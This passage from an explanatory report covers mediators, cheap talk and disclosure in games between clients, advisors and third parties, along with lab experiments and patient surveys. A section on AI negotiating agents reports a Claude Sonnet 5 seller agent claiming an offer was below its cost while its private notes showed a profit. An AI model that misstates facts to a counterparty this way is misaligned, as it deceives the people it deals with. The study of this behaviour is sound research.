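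The mediator can also adapt when the market is more likely to adopt one type. If the probability of type 1 is 0.6, the inventor gets 1/2 without a mediator. The best neutral mediator uses the following odds.

| Design reported | Market reported | Chance that the mediator recommends the project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 0 | 1 | 51% |
| 1 | 0 | 41% |

Either report then gives the inventor a chance of acceptance of about 0.71, and the same holds for the consultant.

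If the inventor confides in the consultant first, a mediator can't restore the consultant's credibility, because the consultant will send whichever report is most likely to lead to acceptance, whether or not there is a match. The inventor then gets 0, as without a mediator.

The investor gains nothing from a mediator who recommends half of the mismatches, and would prefer one who recommended only matches. Both players would then get 1/2. If the mediator recommends a share y of mismatches, the inventor gets (1 + y)/2 and the investor gets 1/2 − y. The two bargain over y, and if the inventor asks for the full 3/4, the investor has no reason to use the mediator.

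### One informed client and two actions

The inventor gains from a mediator because the inventor and the consultant each know half of what matters. A mediator can't help when one client knows everything relevant and the third party has only two actions.

Take a patient who knows how badly a knee hurts and a surgeon who can operate or not. The mediator's recommendation affects the patient only through the chance of an operation. Patients who want one will make the report with the highest chance, x, and patients who don't will make the report with the lowest, y. Let G be the surgeon's total gain from operating on all the patients who want it, and H the total gain from operating on all the others. The surgeon obeys both recommendations if

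xG + yH ≥ 0 and (1 − x)G + (1 − y)H ≤ 0.

Multiplying the first inequality by 1 − y and the second by y, then subtracting, gives (x − y)G ≥ 0. A similar step gives (x − y)H ≤ 0. So if the mediator's advice depends on the report, operating on those who want it is worthwhile for the surgeon on average, and operating on the others is not. The surgeon could then do what each patient asks, which would give every patient what they want and leave the surgeon at least as well off as with the mediator.

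An outsider may still want a mediator. Suppose half of all patients want the operation, and the surgeon gains 1 on average by operating on them and loses 2 by operating on the others. A hospital short of beds could appoint a mediator who recommends surgery for only half of those who want it. A surgeon told not to operate would obey, because most such patients don't need it. The share of patients who have the operation would fall from 50 to 25 percent, leaving both the patients and the surgeon worse off. The patient and the surgeon could not reach this result by talking to each other, since a surgeon who was sure a patient wanted the operation would perform it.

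### Comparing the reports of two informed people

A mediator is much more useful when there are two fully informed clients. *Mediated Cheap Talk Design (with proofs)* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2022) studies two such clients, called senders, and a receiver with two actions. In its opening example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the buyer wants it only if the chance that it is good is at least 3/4. A seller who always wants the sale can't persuade the buyer of anything.

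Suppose the product is a car, and a technician who has tested it also wants the sale whether the car is good or bad. The two report separately to a mediator, who recommends buying if both say the car is good, recommends it a third of the time if both say it is bad, and never recommends it if they disagree. If only one of them lied, the reports would disagree and there would be no sale. A recommended car is good with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4, so the buyer follows the recommendation, and the chance of a sale rises from 0 to 2/3. The buyer breaks even, as the investor did.

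Arieli and colleagues prove that when both senders always want the same action, a mediator can carry out any policy that the receiver is willing to follow. In that case, a mediator who checks one report against the other can replace a binding rule. They add that the senders and the receiver can usually do without the mediator, apart from a small chance of error, if each pair of them has a private channel.

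If the inventor and the consultant each told the other what they knew, both would know whether there was a match, and the mediator could apparently bring the inventor a payoff of 3/4 by comparing their reports. But this works only if neither expects the other to lie, and two people who have just conferred can agree to say "match" every time, as they could without a mediator. One-way confiding is worse, because only one of them would know whether there was a match, and the mediator would have no second informed report to compare.

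### When a binding rule beats every mediator

*The Bounds of Mediated Communication* compares direct talk, mediators and binding rules for a single informed client who, like the inventor, cares only about what the third party does. In one example, a seller on an online platform offers a laptop that suits either general users or specialists, and only the seller knows which. Two general users and one specialist are considering it. The price is 1/3, and the laptop is worth 1 to a buyer it suits and 0 to any other.

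A buyer will pay 1/3 if the laptop has at least a 1/3 chance of suiting them. Only the two general users buy if buyers think the chance that it is a specialist machine is below 1/3. All three buy if they think the chance is between 1/3 and 2/3, and only the specialist buys if it is higher.

Suppose 20 percent of such laptops are specialist machines. If buyers hear nothing, the seller sells two. Direct talk can't raise this number, because the seller would always send the message that sold the most. If the platform could check the laptops and bind itself to a rule, the best rule for the seller would be to label all specialist machines and half of the general ones "could suit anyone". Buyers who saw this label would put the chance of a specialist machine at 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, and all of them would buy. Average sales would be 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6.

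This rule fails if the platform has to rely on the seller's word. A seller would sell 3 laptops by reporting a specialist machine and 2.5 by reporting a general one, so every seller would report a specialist machine. The best the platform can do as a neutral mediator is to attach a risk to that report.

| Seller's report | "Could suit anyone" (3 buy) | "For general users" (2 buy) | "For specialists" (1 buys) | Average sales |
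|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2.33 |
| Specialist | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2.33 |

A seller who reports a specialist machine is more likely to get the best label but may also get the worst one. Either report brings average sales of 2.33, so the seller loses nothing by being honest. The buyers' combined gain from trade is 0.93 if they hear nothing or under the binding rule, and 1.02 with the mediator. The seller would prefer a binding rule, while the buyers would prefer a platform that can't check the seller's report.

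A mediator can match the best binding rule only if every message brings the client the same payoff, and then the client could have sent those messages directly. Suppose instead that the messages bring different payoffs, as these three labels do. Honest reporting requires that the better messages don't systematically go with one report, so the client's payoff after each message must be uncorrelated with what the third party believes. Someone who could check the facts could then send the better messages slightly more often and the worse ones slightly less, without changing the third party's average belief. That would raise the client's payoff, so the mediator's messages did not give the client the highest possible payoff.

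So for this kind of client, whenever a binding rule beats direct talk, it also beats any neutral mediator. The result applies when the inventor has confided in the consultant: a binding rule then brings the inventor 3/4, while direct talk and a mediator both bring 0. It does not cover the five-action example, where the mediator matched the best binding rule, because the client's payoff there depended on the secret as well as the action. It also does not cover the inventor and the consultant reporting separately, because it assumes a single informed person.

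A mediator can still improve on direct talk if a small change in the third party's belief would help the client and a larger change in the same direction would hurt. In the laptop example, raising the probability of a specialist machine from 1/5 to 1/3 wins a customer, and raising it to 1 loses two. The mediator uses the bad outcome to keep the seller honest and the good one to raise sales. Greater confidence in a match never makes an investor less willing to accept, so a mediator who hears only the consultant has no bad outcome to use. If buyers initially put the probability of a specialist machine above 2/3, a mediator would not help the seller either, although a binding rule would.

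The same pattern can arise in lobbying. A lobbyist who wants an ambitious policy needs the policymaker to be sure enough to act, but not so sure as to choose a modest one. The worse the consequences of a wrong choice, the wider the range of starting beliefs for which the lobbyist gains from an intermediary.

### A third party who makes the promise

So far, the client's side has had to bind itself, but the third party can bind itself instead. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* points this out when it compares direct talk and mediation with a fixed action rule. In the school board example, the board could promise to grant whatever the principal asks for, up to a cap.

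If the principal wants $50,000 more than the repairs cost, the best cap is $950,000. Principals whose repairs cost less than $900,000 ask for $50,000 too much, and the others get $950,000. With this cap, the board's expected loss is 0.0023, compared with about 0.016 if the principal speaks directly or through the best mediator. The principal's expected loss falls from 0.018 to 0.0003. If the principal wants $333,000 too much, the best cap is $667,000, and the board's expected loss is 0.062, compared with 0.074 with the best mediator and 0.083 without any message.

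The board has to keep its word to get these results. It can tell from a request for $450,000 that the repairs cost $400,000. If principals expect it to grant only $400,000, their figures will become as meaningless as the patient's were. The inventor can't use this kind of promise, because someone who wants acceptance in every case would always ask for it.

### Rivals who report and then act

In all these examples, the people who report to the mediator take no further part. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, study competitors who report private information to a mediator, receive private recommendations, and then choose what to do. Their examples include landlords whose data went into RealPage's software, which recommended rents to competing buildings. Such landlords can misreport their data and then depart from the recommended rent.

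Dai and Merotto's result depends on whether a player who wants to do more also cares more about what the others do. Suppose firms sell similar products and each knows only its own costs. A high-cost firm wants to charge more, but it earns little on each sale, so it gains less than a low-cost firm does when rivals raise their prices. A firm that reports high costs will follow the mediator's recommendations willingly only if it expects higher prices from its rivals. But low-cost firms value those higher prices most, so they would claim to have high costs. Dai and Merotto prove that no mediator can get useful information from such firms, whatever the distribution of costs.

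The outcome can be different if each firm knows its own demand. A firm with high demand wants to charge more and also gains more when its rivals do. The mediator can ask each firm whether its demand is below some cutoff and, if they all say yes, sometimes announce that they did. A firm that reports low demand learns something useful but must also expect lower prices from its rivals, while a firm that reports high demand learns nothing extra.

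The firm with the lowest possible demand loses the least when its rivals charge less. If even this firm would rather claim high demand, no firm will honestly report low demand. The mediator therefore succeeds only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average.

For example, suppose each of two firms sells a quantity equal to its own demand level, minus half a unit for every dollar of its own price, plus a quarter of a unit for every dollar of its rival's price. The average demand level is 10, and each unit costs $4 to make. Dai and Merotto's condition then requires that the demand level can fall below 2.8. If production cost nothing, the threshold would be 2, because firms with higher margins gain more from misleading each other.

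Every firm, whatever its demand, does at least as well with an honest mediator as with none, and whenever useful communication is possible, some mediation rule makes all the firms strictly better off. The model leaves out the customers, who pay the prices the firms are coordinating. Public announcements would not achieve the same result in this market, because every firm would announce whatever led its rivals to charge the most.

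Firms may also agree in advance to share what they will learn, but be unwilling to report it truthfully once they know it. Suppose each firm privately learns its own quality, and each extra point of quality adds 0.2 to its demand level and $0.80 to its cost per unit. With the same two firms as before, sharing would raise their combined expected profit, and each would agree to it before learning its quality if the mediator could then read the data directly. But once the firms know their quality, no mediator can get them to report it honestly. Here the cost effect dominates, as it does when firms differ only in costs.

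This happens whenever the share of the effect that falls on demand is between 1/11 and 1/3. Below that range, even perfect sharing would not raise the firms' combined payoff, and above it, honest reports may become possible. A client who expects to want a mediator should therefore consider signing up early and giving the mediator direct access to the records, because an offer to report later may be worth nothing.

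### Mediators with interests of their own

A neutral mediator may not be available, and the client may have to go through someone who cares about the result to reach the third party. As the example of the school's finance officer showed, a biased intermediary who randomizes can sometimes help a client who cannot bind anyone. The situation is different when the client's side can commit to a rule.

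Suppose the consultant is bound by a disclosure rule but can reach the investor only through a broker who knows nothing about the project. The broker sees the consultant's rule and then commits to a rule for what to pass on. The broker earns 1 if the investor accepts a match, loses 1 if the investor accepts a mismatch, and earns 0.3 from a further study if the investor hears nothing.

If the consultant recommends half of the mismatches, the broker expects 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25 from passing the recommendations on. That is too little, so the broker passes on nothing and the inventor gets 0. The consultant therefore does better to recommend only 40 percent of the mismatches. The broker then expects 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which is just enough for the broker to pass everything on. The inventor gets 0.7 and the investor gets 0.1, compared with 0.75 and 0 if recommendations of half the mismatches had reached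 the investor.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* proves that a single mediator who can only blur the sender's information never raises the sender's payoff, because the sender could have blurred it in the same way. The sender therefore has to choose a rule that the mediator will not want to blur, and sometimes that rule reveals more than the sender would reveal without a mediator.

*Mediated Persuasion* (Kosenko, 2020) finds the same division of gains when a sender and a mediator each choose a rule: the sender never benefits, and the receiver might. The receiver benefits when the mediator's interests differ slightly from the receiver's, so that the mediator wants to reveal more than the sender does but not everything. A mediator who shares the receiver's interests exactly can be useless. In the broker example, such a broker would pass on the consultant's original recommendations, since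 they do the investor no harm, and the investor would get 0.

A second mediator can undo the damage done by the first. In one example from *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators*, with numbers added, an engineer knows whether a bridge is safe and reports through a manager and then a director to a board. The bridge is safe with probability 1/2, and everyone's payoff depends on how likely the board thinks it is to be safe.

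| Board's probability that the bridge is safe | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Manager | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Director | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |

Everyone gets 0 at any other probability. If the manager reports straight to the board, they will call every unsafe bridge and a third of the safe ones "doubtful", and the rest "safe". The board then puts the chance that a doubtful bridge is safe at 1/4. The manager always gets 1, and the engineer gets 1 only when the board is certain, which is a third of the time.

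Now the manager reports to the board through the director. If the manager blurs the report in this way, the director gets 1/3 on average by passing it on and 2/3 by saying nothing. The director therefore says nothing, the board stays at 1/2, and the manager gets 0. If the manager passes on everything, so does the director, and the manager gets 1/2 on average. The manager therefore passes on everything, and the engineer gets 1, as if there were nobody in between.

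A client who must use an intermediary with a stake in the outcome may gain from adding a second one further along the chain, if that person would react badly to a blurred message. This works only if both intermediaries publicly fix their rules for passing on messages and know each other's aims. If the client has two separate routes to the third party, and messages travel both ways, the client can also compare what arrived by each route and resend anything an intermediary distorted.

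### What each arrangement brings the inventor

The table below covers the version of the inventor's problem where the design and market are as likely to match as not, and exposing the design causes no loss. "Proof" means that the consultant can prove a match once told the design.

| Arrangement | Inventor | Investor |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody speaks, or only one of the two speaks to the investor | 0 | 0 |
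| Inventor confides, and the consultant has proof | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Inventor and consultant both publish their evidence | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Inventor confides, and the consultant has no proof | 0 | 0 |
| Inventor confides, and the consultant has no proof but loses more than 1 if a project fails | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Inventor and consultant report separately to the investor, without proof | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| They report separately, but half of all such pairs have secretly conferred | 3/4 on average | 0 |
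| They report separately, but all such pairs have secretly conferred | 0 | 0 |
| They report separately to a neutral mediator | 3/4 | 0 |
| Inventor confides, and the consultant then reports to a neutral mediator | 0 | 0 |
| Inventor confides, and a binding rule governs the consultant | 3/4 | 0 |
| Inventor confides, a binding rule governs the consultant, and the broker passes on the recommendations | 0.70 | 0.10 |
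| Inventor consults before choosing a design, and the consultant has proof | 1 | 1 |

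## Comparing the predictions with what people and AI agents do

Each of the studies below tests only part of the three-player case, in which a client decides whether to tell a secret to a loyal, better-informed advisor who may then speak to a third party. They examine whether people are more honest with a neutral mediator, how listeners respond, what AI agents do with the other side's secret, and what patients keep from doctors.

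A direct test could use the inventor's game. Subjects playing inventors would choose whether to tell the consultant the design. The experimenter would vary whether the consultant can prove a match and whether the investor knows that the two have talked. With proof, confiding should raise the inventor's payoff from 0 to 1/2. Without proof, separate reports should bring the inventor 1/2, and confiding should lower that to 0.

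### Talking through a noisy mediator

In a 2019 draft, Blume and colleagues describe an experiment with 456 students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Half played clients and half played third parties for 60 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each. The client learned whether the state was A or B, which were equally likely, and sent one of two messages. The third party then chose L, C or R. Each cell lists the client's points, then the third party's.

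| State | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110, 120 | 10, 0 | 60, 100 |
| B | 80, 0 | 10, 120 | 130, 90 |

Subjects earned one Hong Kong dollar per point, averaged over two randomly chosen rounds, plus a fee of HK$30 for taking part.

A third party who knows nothing chooses R, which gives both players an average of 95. Direct talk cannot improve on this. If the third party believed the client's messages, a client in state B would get 10 by admitting this and 80 by claiming A, so every client would claim A.

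The mediator in the experiment was a computer that always passed on "B" but changed "A" to "B" half the time. If clients are honest, a third party who hears "A" knows the state is A and chooses L. A third party who hears "B" puts the chance of state A at 1/3 and does best by choosing R. A client in state B then gets 130 by being honest and an average of 105 by lying. The client's average payoff rises to 107.5 and the third party's to 100.

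The table compares these predictions with the last ten rounds.

| | Direct talk, predicted | Direct talk, observed | Mediator, predicted | Mediator, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients in state B who admit it | 0% | 12% | 100% | 75% |
| Third parties who choose L after hearing "A" | 0% | 13% | 100% | 68% |
| Client's average payoff | 95 | 81 | 107.5 | 86 |
| Third party's average payoff | 95 | 86 | 100 | 90 |

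The mediator made clients much more honest and raised both players' payoffs by about 5 points. But with or without the mediator, third parties earned less than the 95 points they could have expected by ignoring every message and choosing R.

Some of the shortfall came from third parties who misunderstood the mediator. After hearing "B", 23 percent of third parties chose C, which is best only for someone fairly sure that the state is B. That choice is a mistake whatever they believe about the clients, because the mediator's changes ensure that at least a third of "B" messages come from state A. Blume and colleagues suggest that about a fifth of the players treated the mediator as if it weren't there.

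These mistakes also weakened the clients' reason to be honest. Given how third parties responded, a client in state B gained only 3 or 4 points on average from telling the truth, instead of 25, so it is not surprising that a quarter of them lied. A mediator's noise protects a client only if the third party knows about the noise and allows for it.

In direct talk, clients were at first more honest than the theory predicts. In the first ten rounds, 39 percent of clients in state B admitted it, and third parties who heard "A" chose L almost half the time. Both became less common with experience. *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) compares messages in numbers with messages in ordinary language. Cheap talk experiments generally support the prediction that people reveal less as their interests diverge, but people also reveal more than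 they would in equilibrium. A client who is new to a situation may therefore reveal too much, and a new listener may believe too much.

The wording of messages can matter too. In the draft, it made no difference whether messages stated a fact ("the state is A") or recommended an action ("choose L"). In the version that Blume and colleagues published in 2023, however, the mediator improved communication only when the available language fitted its rule. They had predicted this by assuming that players start from the literal meaning of a message and reason from there. Standard ways of choosing among equilibria all predicted that the mediator would work in both cases.

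### Other ways of protecting an informant

Blume and colleagues also summarize related experiments. In a study of whistleblowing in organizations, Sylvain Chassang and Christian Zehnder (2019) found that reporting through a neutral mediator conveyed more information than direct questions did. The die-rolling method for sensitive surveys did better than they had predicted.

In another experiment, Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) paid subjects a small reward for honesty. In theory, the reward was too small to make them answer a direct question truthfully, but large enough when a randomizing device hid what their answers meant. The device made subjects more honest, but many still lied. Such lies bias the usual estimate of how common a trait is, which assumes that everyone follows the instructions. Suppose 20 percent of people have the trait, and a quarter of them answer as if they did not. With the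 die described earlier, about 38 percent of people would say yes instead of 40 percent, and the estimate would fall from 20 to 15 percent.

In a laboratory experiment, Guillaume Fréchette, Alessandro Lizzeri and Jacopo Perego (2022) varied the chance that senders could secretly replace the message produced by their chosen disclosure rule. The harder the rule was to break, the more information senders conveyed, as theory predicts when nobody can check the messages. But some senders behaved as if they could not bind themselves even when they could. So a client who relies on an advisor's binding rule needs the advisor to understand how to use it.

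### Two opponents with secret strengths

A neutral mediator can help two people who both have secrets. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020), 144 subjects, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College, bargained in pairs over 100 points. Each player was strong or weak and knew only their own strength. If a pair failed to agree, the points shrank to 70. A strong player facing a weak one took all 70, and two players of equal strength got 35 each.

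In one treatment, the players sent each other messages about their strength, or stayed silent, and then made their demands. In another, they reported privately to a computer, which either proposed a division or did not mediate. A proposal took effect only if both players accepted it. The computer followed the rule that should, in theory, produce the most agreements, and the players could see this rule throughout.

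When half of all players were strong, the rule was as follows.

| Reports | What the computer did |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposed 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposed 70–30 in favor of the strong player 5/8 of the time, and 50–50 otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposed 50–50 half the time, and refused to mediate otherwise |

The threat of refusal discourages weak players from claiming to be strong. Because a strong and a weak player are sometimes offered an equal split, a strong player who is offered 50 cannot tell whether the opponent is weak.

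In theory, weak players should admit their weakness to the computer, and mediation should produce many more agreements than direct talk. The predictions below for direct talk come from the equilibria that Casella and colleagues found closest to a plausible way of playing the game.

| Share of strong players | Who receives the reports | Weak players who admit it | Agreements predicted | Agreements observed |
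|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | The opponent | 31% | 59% | 57% |
| 1/2 | The computer | 57% | 88% | 55% |
| 1/3 | The opponent | 30% | 44% | 49% |
| 1/3 | The computer | 64% | 78% | 46% |

Weak players were about twice as honest with the computer as with their opponents, but this did not lead to more agreements.

One reason is that the best rule gives players only just enough reason to follow it. Take a strong player who has reported honestly and is offered 50 when half of all players are strong. If everybody is honest, the opponent is strong and the computer makes this offer in 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of cases, and the opponent is weak and the computer makes it in 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16. Given the offer, the opponent is strong with probability 4/7, so fighting is worth 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50 on average, the same as the offer.

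If one weak player in ten claims to be strong, the probability that the opponent is strong falls to about 56 percent and fighting is worth 50.3, so every strong player should refuse. Casella and colleagues prove that any amount of lying has this effect. Even if lies are very rare, refusals by strong players cut the predicted share of agreements from 88 to about 56 percent.

Subjects didn't follow this logic strictly. Strong players who had reported honestly accepted about 64 percent of equal offers, more than they should have, given how many weak players lied. Still, 93 percent of strong players and 64 percent of weak ones earned within 5 percent of the most they could have, given what others did. Although most players lost little, their mistakes together caused many negotiations to fail.

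Casella and colleagues also let subjects act as mediators, without training or an announced rule. These mediators earned 60 points if both players accepted their proposal, 20 if either refused it, and 40 for declining to mediate. Weak players were honest with them 38 percent of the time when half the players were strong and 49 percent when a third were. The agreement rate fell to 50 and 40 percent, respectively, lower than with no mediator. The human mediators proposed a division more often than the computer did when both players claimed to be strong, which made it safer for weak players to lie.

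The subjects' trust in the mediator may also matter. In *When Does Mediation Work?*, Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux had pairs bargain after a task in which it was unclear whether effort or luck had decided who did better. Recommendations from a mediator did not reliably lead to more, faster or fairer agreements. In preliminary results, however, subjects who trusted the mediator did better on all three counts than subjects who had no mediator. People who trust mediators may also be more willing to compromise, so trust itself may not explain the difference.

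### Leaving the inventor some room for error

The inventor's best neutral mediator has the same weakness as the computer, because recommending half of the projects whose reports differ leaves the investor just willing to accept. If a share f of inventors misreport their design, by mistake or out of mistrust, while consultants report honestly, the chance that a recommended project is a match falls from 2/3 to 2/3 − f/3. The investor then rejects every recommendation, for any f above zero.

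A mediator who expects some false reports can keep the investor interested by recommending fewer projects whose reports differ. The largest share of these projects it can recommend is (1 − 3f)/(2 − 3f).

| Inventors who misreport | Share of differing reports the mediator can recommend | Inventor's payoff under this rule | Inventor's payoff if the mediator still recommends half |
|---|---|---|---|
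| None | 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 41% | 0.71 | 0 |
| 25% | 20% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 33% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |

Planning for one false report in ten reduces the inventor's payoff by only 0.04, while failing to plan for it reduces the payoff by 0.75. Casella and colleagues similarly suggest, based on their results, a rule that makes honesty and acceptance clearly better than the alternatives. In their game with equal numbers of strong and weak players, a rule that always lets players infer the opponent's report would in theory produce agreement 80 percent of the time instead of 88, but would still work with a small amount of lying. They did not test this rule.

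### When the other side's AI agent learns the secret

A client who tells an AI agent how much they would pay may worry that the seller's agent will find out. Erdogan and colleagues tested what happens when it does, using ten language models in simple markets. Their experiments show how the outcome changes as the agents learn more about the other side. They don't show whether a client gains by confiding in an agent, because every agent always knew its own client's values.

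In the simplest market, a seller's agent and a buyer's agent bargained over one item. The item's cost to the seller and its value to the buyer each lay between 20 and 100, and a deal was always possible. There were 15 pairs of cost and value, and each side made the first offer in half of the negotiations. Under "partial information" in the table, the agents also knew that some price would benefit both. Under "full information," they knew the exact cost and value.

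| GPT-5.1 agents, two messages | Seller's share of the gains, partial information | Seller's share of the gains, full information |
|---|---|---|
| Seller makes the offer | 68.8% | 97.3% |
| Buyer makes the offer | 27.4% | 0.4% |

For a buyer who would pay up to $1,000 for something that cost the seller $400, these shares mean that full information raises the price from about $813 to $984 if the seller makes the only offer. If the buyer makes it, full information lowers the price from about $564 to $402.

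Erdogan and colleagues also gave the exact figures to only one side. With two messages and the seller making the offer, informing only the seller's agent raised the seller's gain for all ten models, compared with partial information. When the buyer made the offer, it did not raise the seller's gain for nine of the ten. A leaked price limit therefore hurts a player most when the other side can make a final offer.

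More information helped agents reach agreement but often made the deals less equal. In four-message negotiations, full information raised GPT-5.1's rate of reaching a deal from 70 to 93 percent. But Erdogan and colleagues' measure of how evenly the two sides shared the gains, which is 1 for an equal split, fell from 0.84 to 0.24, roughly a change from a 70–30 split to a 94–6 split. Longer conversations reduced the imbalance for several models. For GPT-6 Sol, the score under full information rose from 0.06 with two messages to 0.83 with six.

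Secrecy can also prevent a deal when the possible gains from trade are small. In one negotiation, the item cost the seller 22.4 and was worth 26.6 to the buyer. The seller's agent, a Claude Sonnet 5 model, said that an offer of 25 was below its cost, although its private notes recorded a profit of 2.6. It later turned down 26 too, and the negotiation ended without a deal. When Erdogan and colleagues paired different models, full information improved the average result for every pair in markets with small possible gains. In markets with large possible gains, it lowered the average result for every pair that included GPT-5.1. A client with little room to bargain therefore has more reason to reveal their limit than one with plenty.

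Agents sometimes misused even their own client's secret. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price that would have cost its client money in 13 of 270 negotiations, though a safeguard blocked the deals. In 11 of these cases, the model had concluded in its written reasoning that it should reject the offer. So even an advisor that shares the client's goals and knows the secret can make a mistake that the client would not have made.

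### Trading several goods, and using an AI mediator

When agents exchange goods, information about the other side can increase the total gains as well as change who gets them. Erdogan and colleagues used 90 markets with two goods to compare telling agents only which good the other side preferred with telling them exactly how much it valued each good.

| Model | Share of possible gains achieved when agents know the ranking | Share achieved when they know exact values |
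|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 98% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69% | 79% |

GPT-6 Sol already found nearly the best trades without exact values, and having them mainly helped it push for a larger share. In markets where the second agent had more room to do this, full information raised that agent's gain by 11 percentage points of the maximum total gain and lowered the other agent's by 22.5. Claude Sonnet 5 found better trades with exact values, and both sides gained. Exact values were also more useful in complex markets, improving results for nine of the ten models when there were ten goods instead of two.

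Full information did the most harm in an auction where three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. Sellers asked for more, most buyers offered less, and profitable trades failed. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 95 percent of the possible gains when they knew only who valued the item most and whose costs were lowest, but 64 percent when they knew every value and cost.

Erdogan and colleagues then gave the information to a mediator. In 30 of the two-good markets, another copy of the same model proposed a trade meant to maximize total gains, and the two agents could accept or refuse it. When the mediator knew the agents' exact values, it achieved close to the maximum for all four models tested. When it had less information, agents who bargained directly did better, because they could learn about each other by talking. People who want an AI mediator to find a good trade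 therefore have reason to tell it their exact values, provided that it keeps them from the other side.

This comparison also changed the agents' instructions and the way they communicated, so it doesn't isolate the effect of moving the information. The experimenters also gave the mediator true values. Real clients would report their own, and the theory of mediation predicts that they would lie if lying benefited them. The other experiments are limited too, because the agents had explicit instructions to maximize their own side's gain, the researchers set the models to a low level of reasoning, and the reported uncertainty doesn't include how much a model's answers would vary if it played the same market again. The large differences between models suggest that clients should test the particular agent they plan to use.

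### What patients keep from doctors

Unlike laboratory subjects, whose secrets are invented, patients have real secrets, and a doctor usually knows better than they do what a symptom or habit implies. In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018) asked 4,510 US adults in two online surveys whether they had ever withheld any of seven types of relevant information from a clinician. Most had. They were especially likely to keep quiet when they disagreed with a recommendation or had misunderstood an instruction. Common reasons were not wanting the clinician to judge them and not wanting to hear how harmful their behavior was.

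Silence after a disagreement fits the prediction that people reveal less when their interests seem further apart. A patient who does not want to change their diet may see little point in describing it to a doctor who will insist on a change. But confiding can also be unpleasant in itself because the patient wants to avoid being judged, and this can outweigh the benefit even if the doctor wants exactly what the patient wants and tells nobody.

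Patients also have trouble judging the benefit. Suppose that admitting to heavy drinking feels as bad as losing $5, and that there is a 1 in 50 chance that the doctor is about to prescribe a drug that would react with alcohol and do $1,000 of harm. The average benefit of speaking up is $20. A patient who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 would put the benefit at $1 and say nothing. The doctor could correct the estimate, but only after learning about the drinking.

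Some patients withhold much more serious facts. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* covers two samples, of 1,264 and 1,398 people, who had faced dangers such as abuse or suicidal thoughts. A relatively high percentage had not told a clinician. The odds of staying silent were 1.66 times as high for women as for men in one sample and 1.33 times as high in the other. Younger people were also more likely to stay silent in both samples, and people in poorer health were more likely to in one. So the people a doctor could help most may be among the least likely to confide.

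The samples were not random, so the results may not hold for all US adults, and people may forget what they withheld or be unwilling to admit it. The surveys also don't establish whether the patients who kept quiet were wrong to do so. A patient living with an abusive partner may reasonably fear what would happen if the partner found out about the conversation. To separate that fear from shame, researchers would need to vary what patients know about whom the doctor can tell and compare how much they disclose.

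The survey of lawyers that Allen and colleagues cite covers what lawyers kept from opponents, not what clients had kept from the lawyers.
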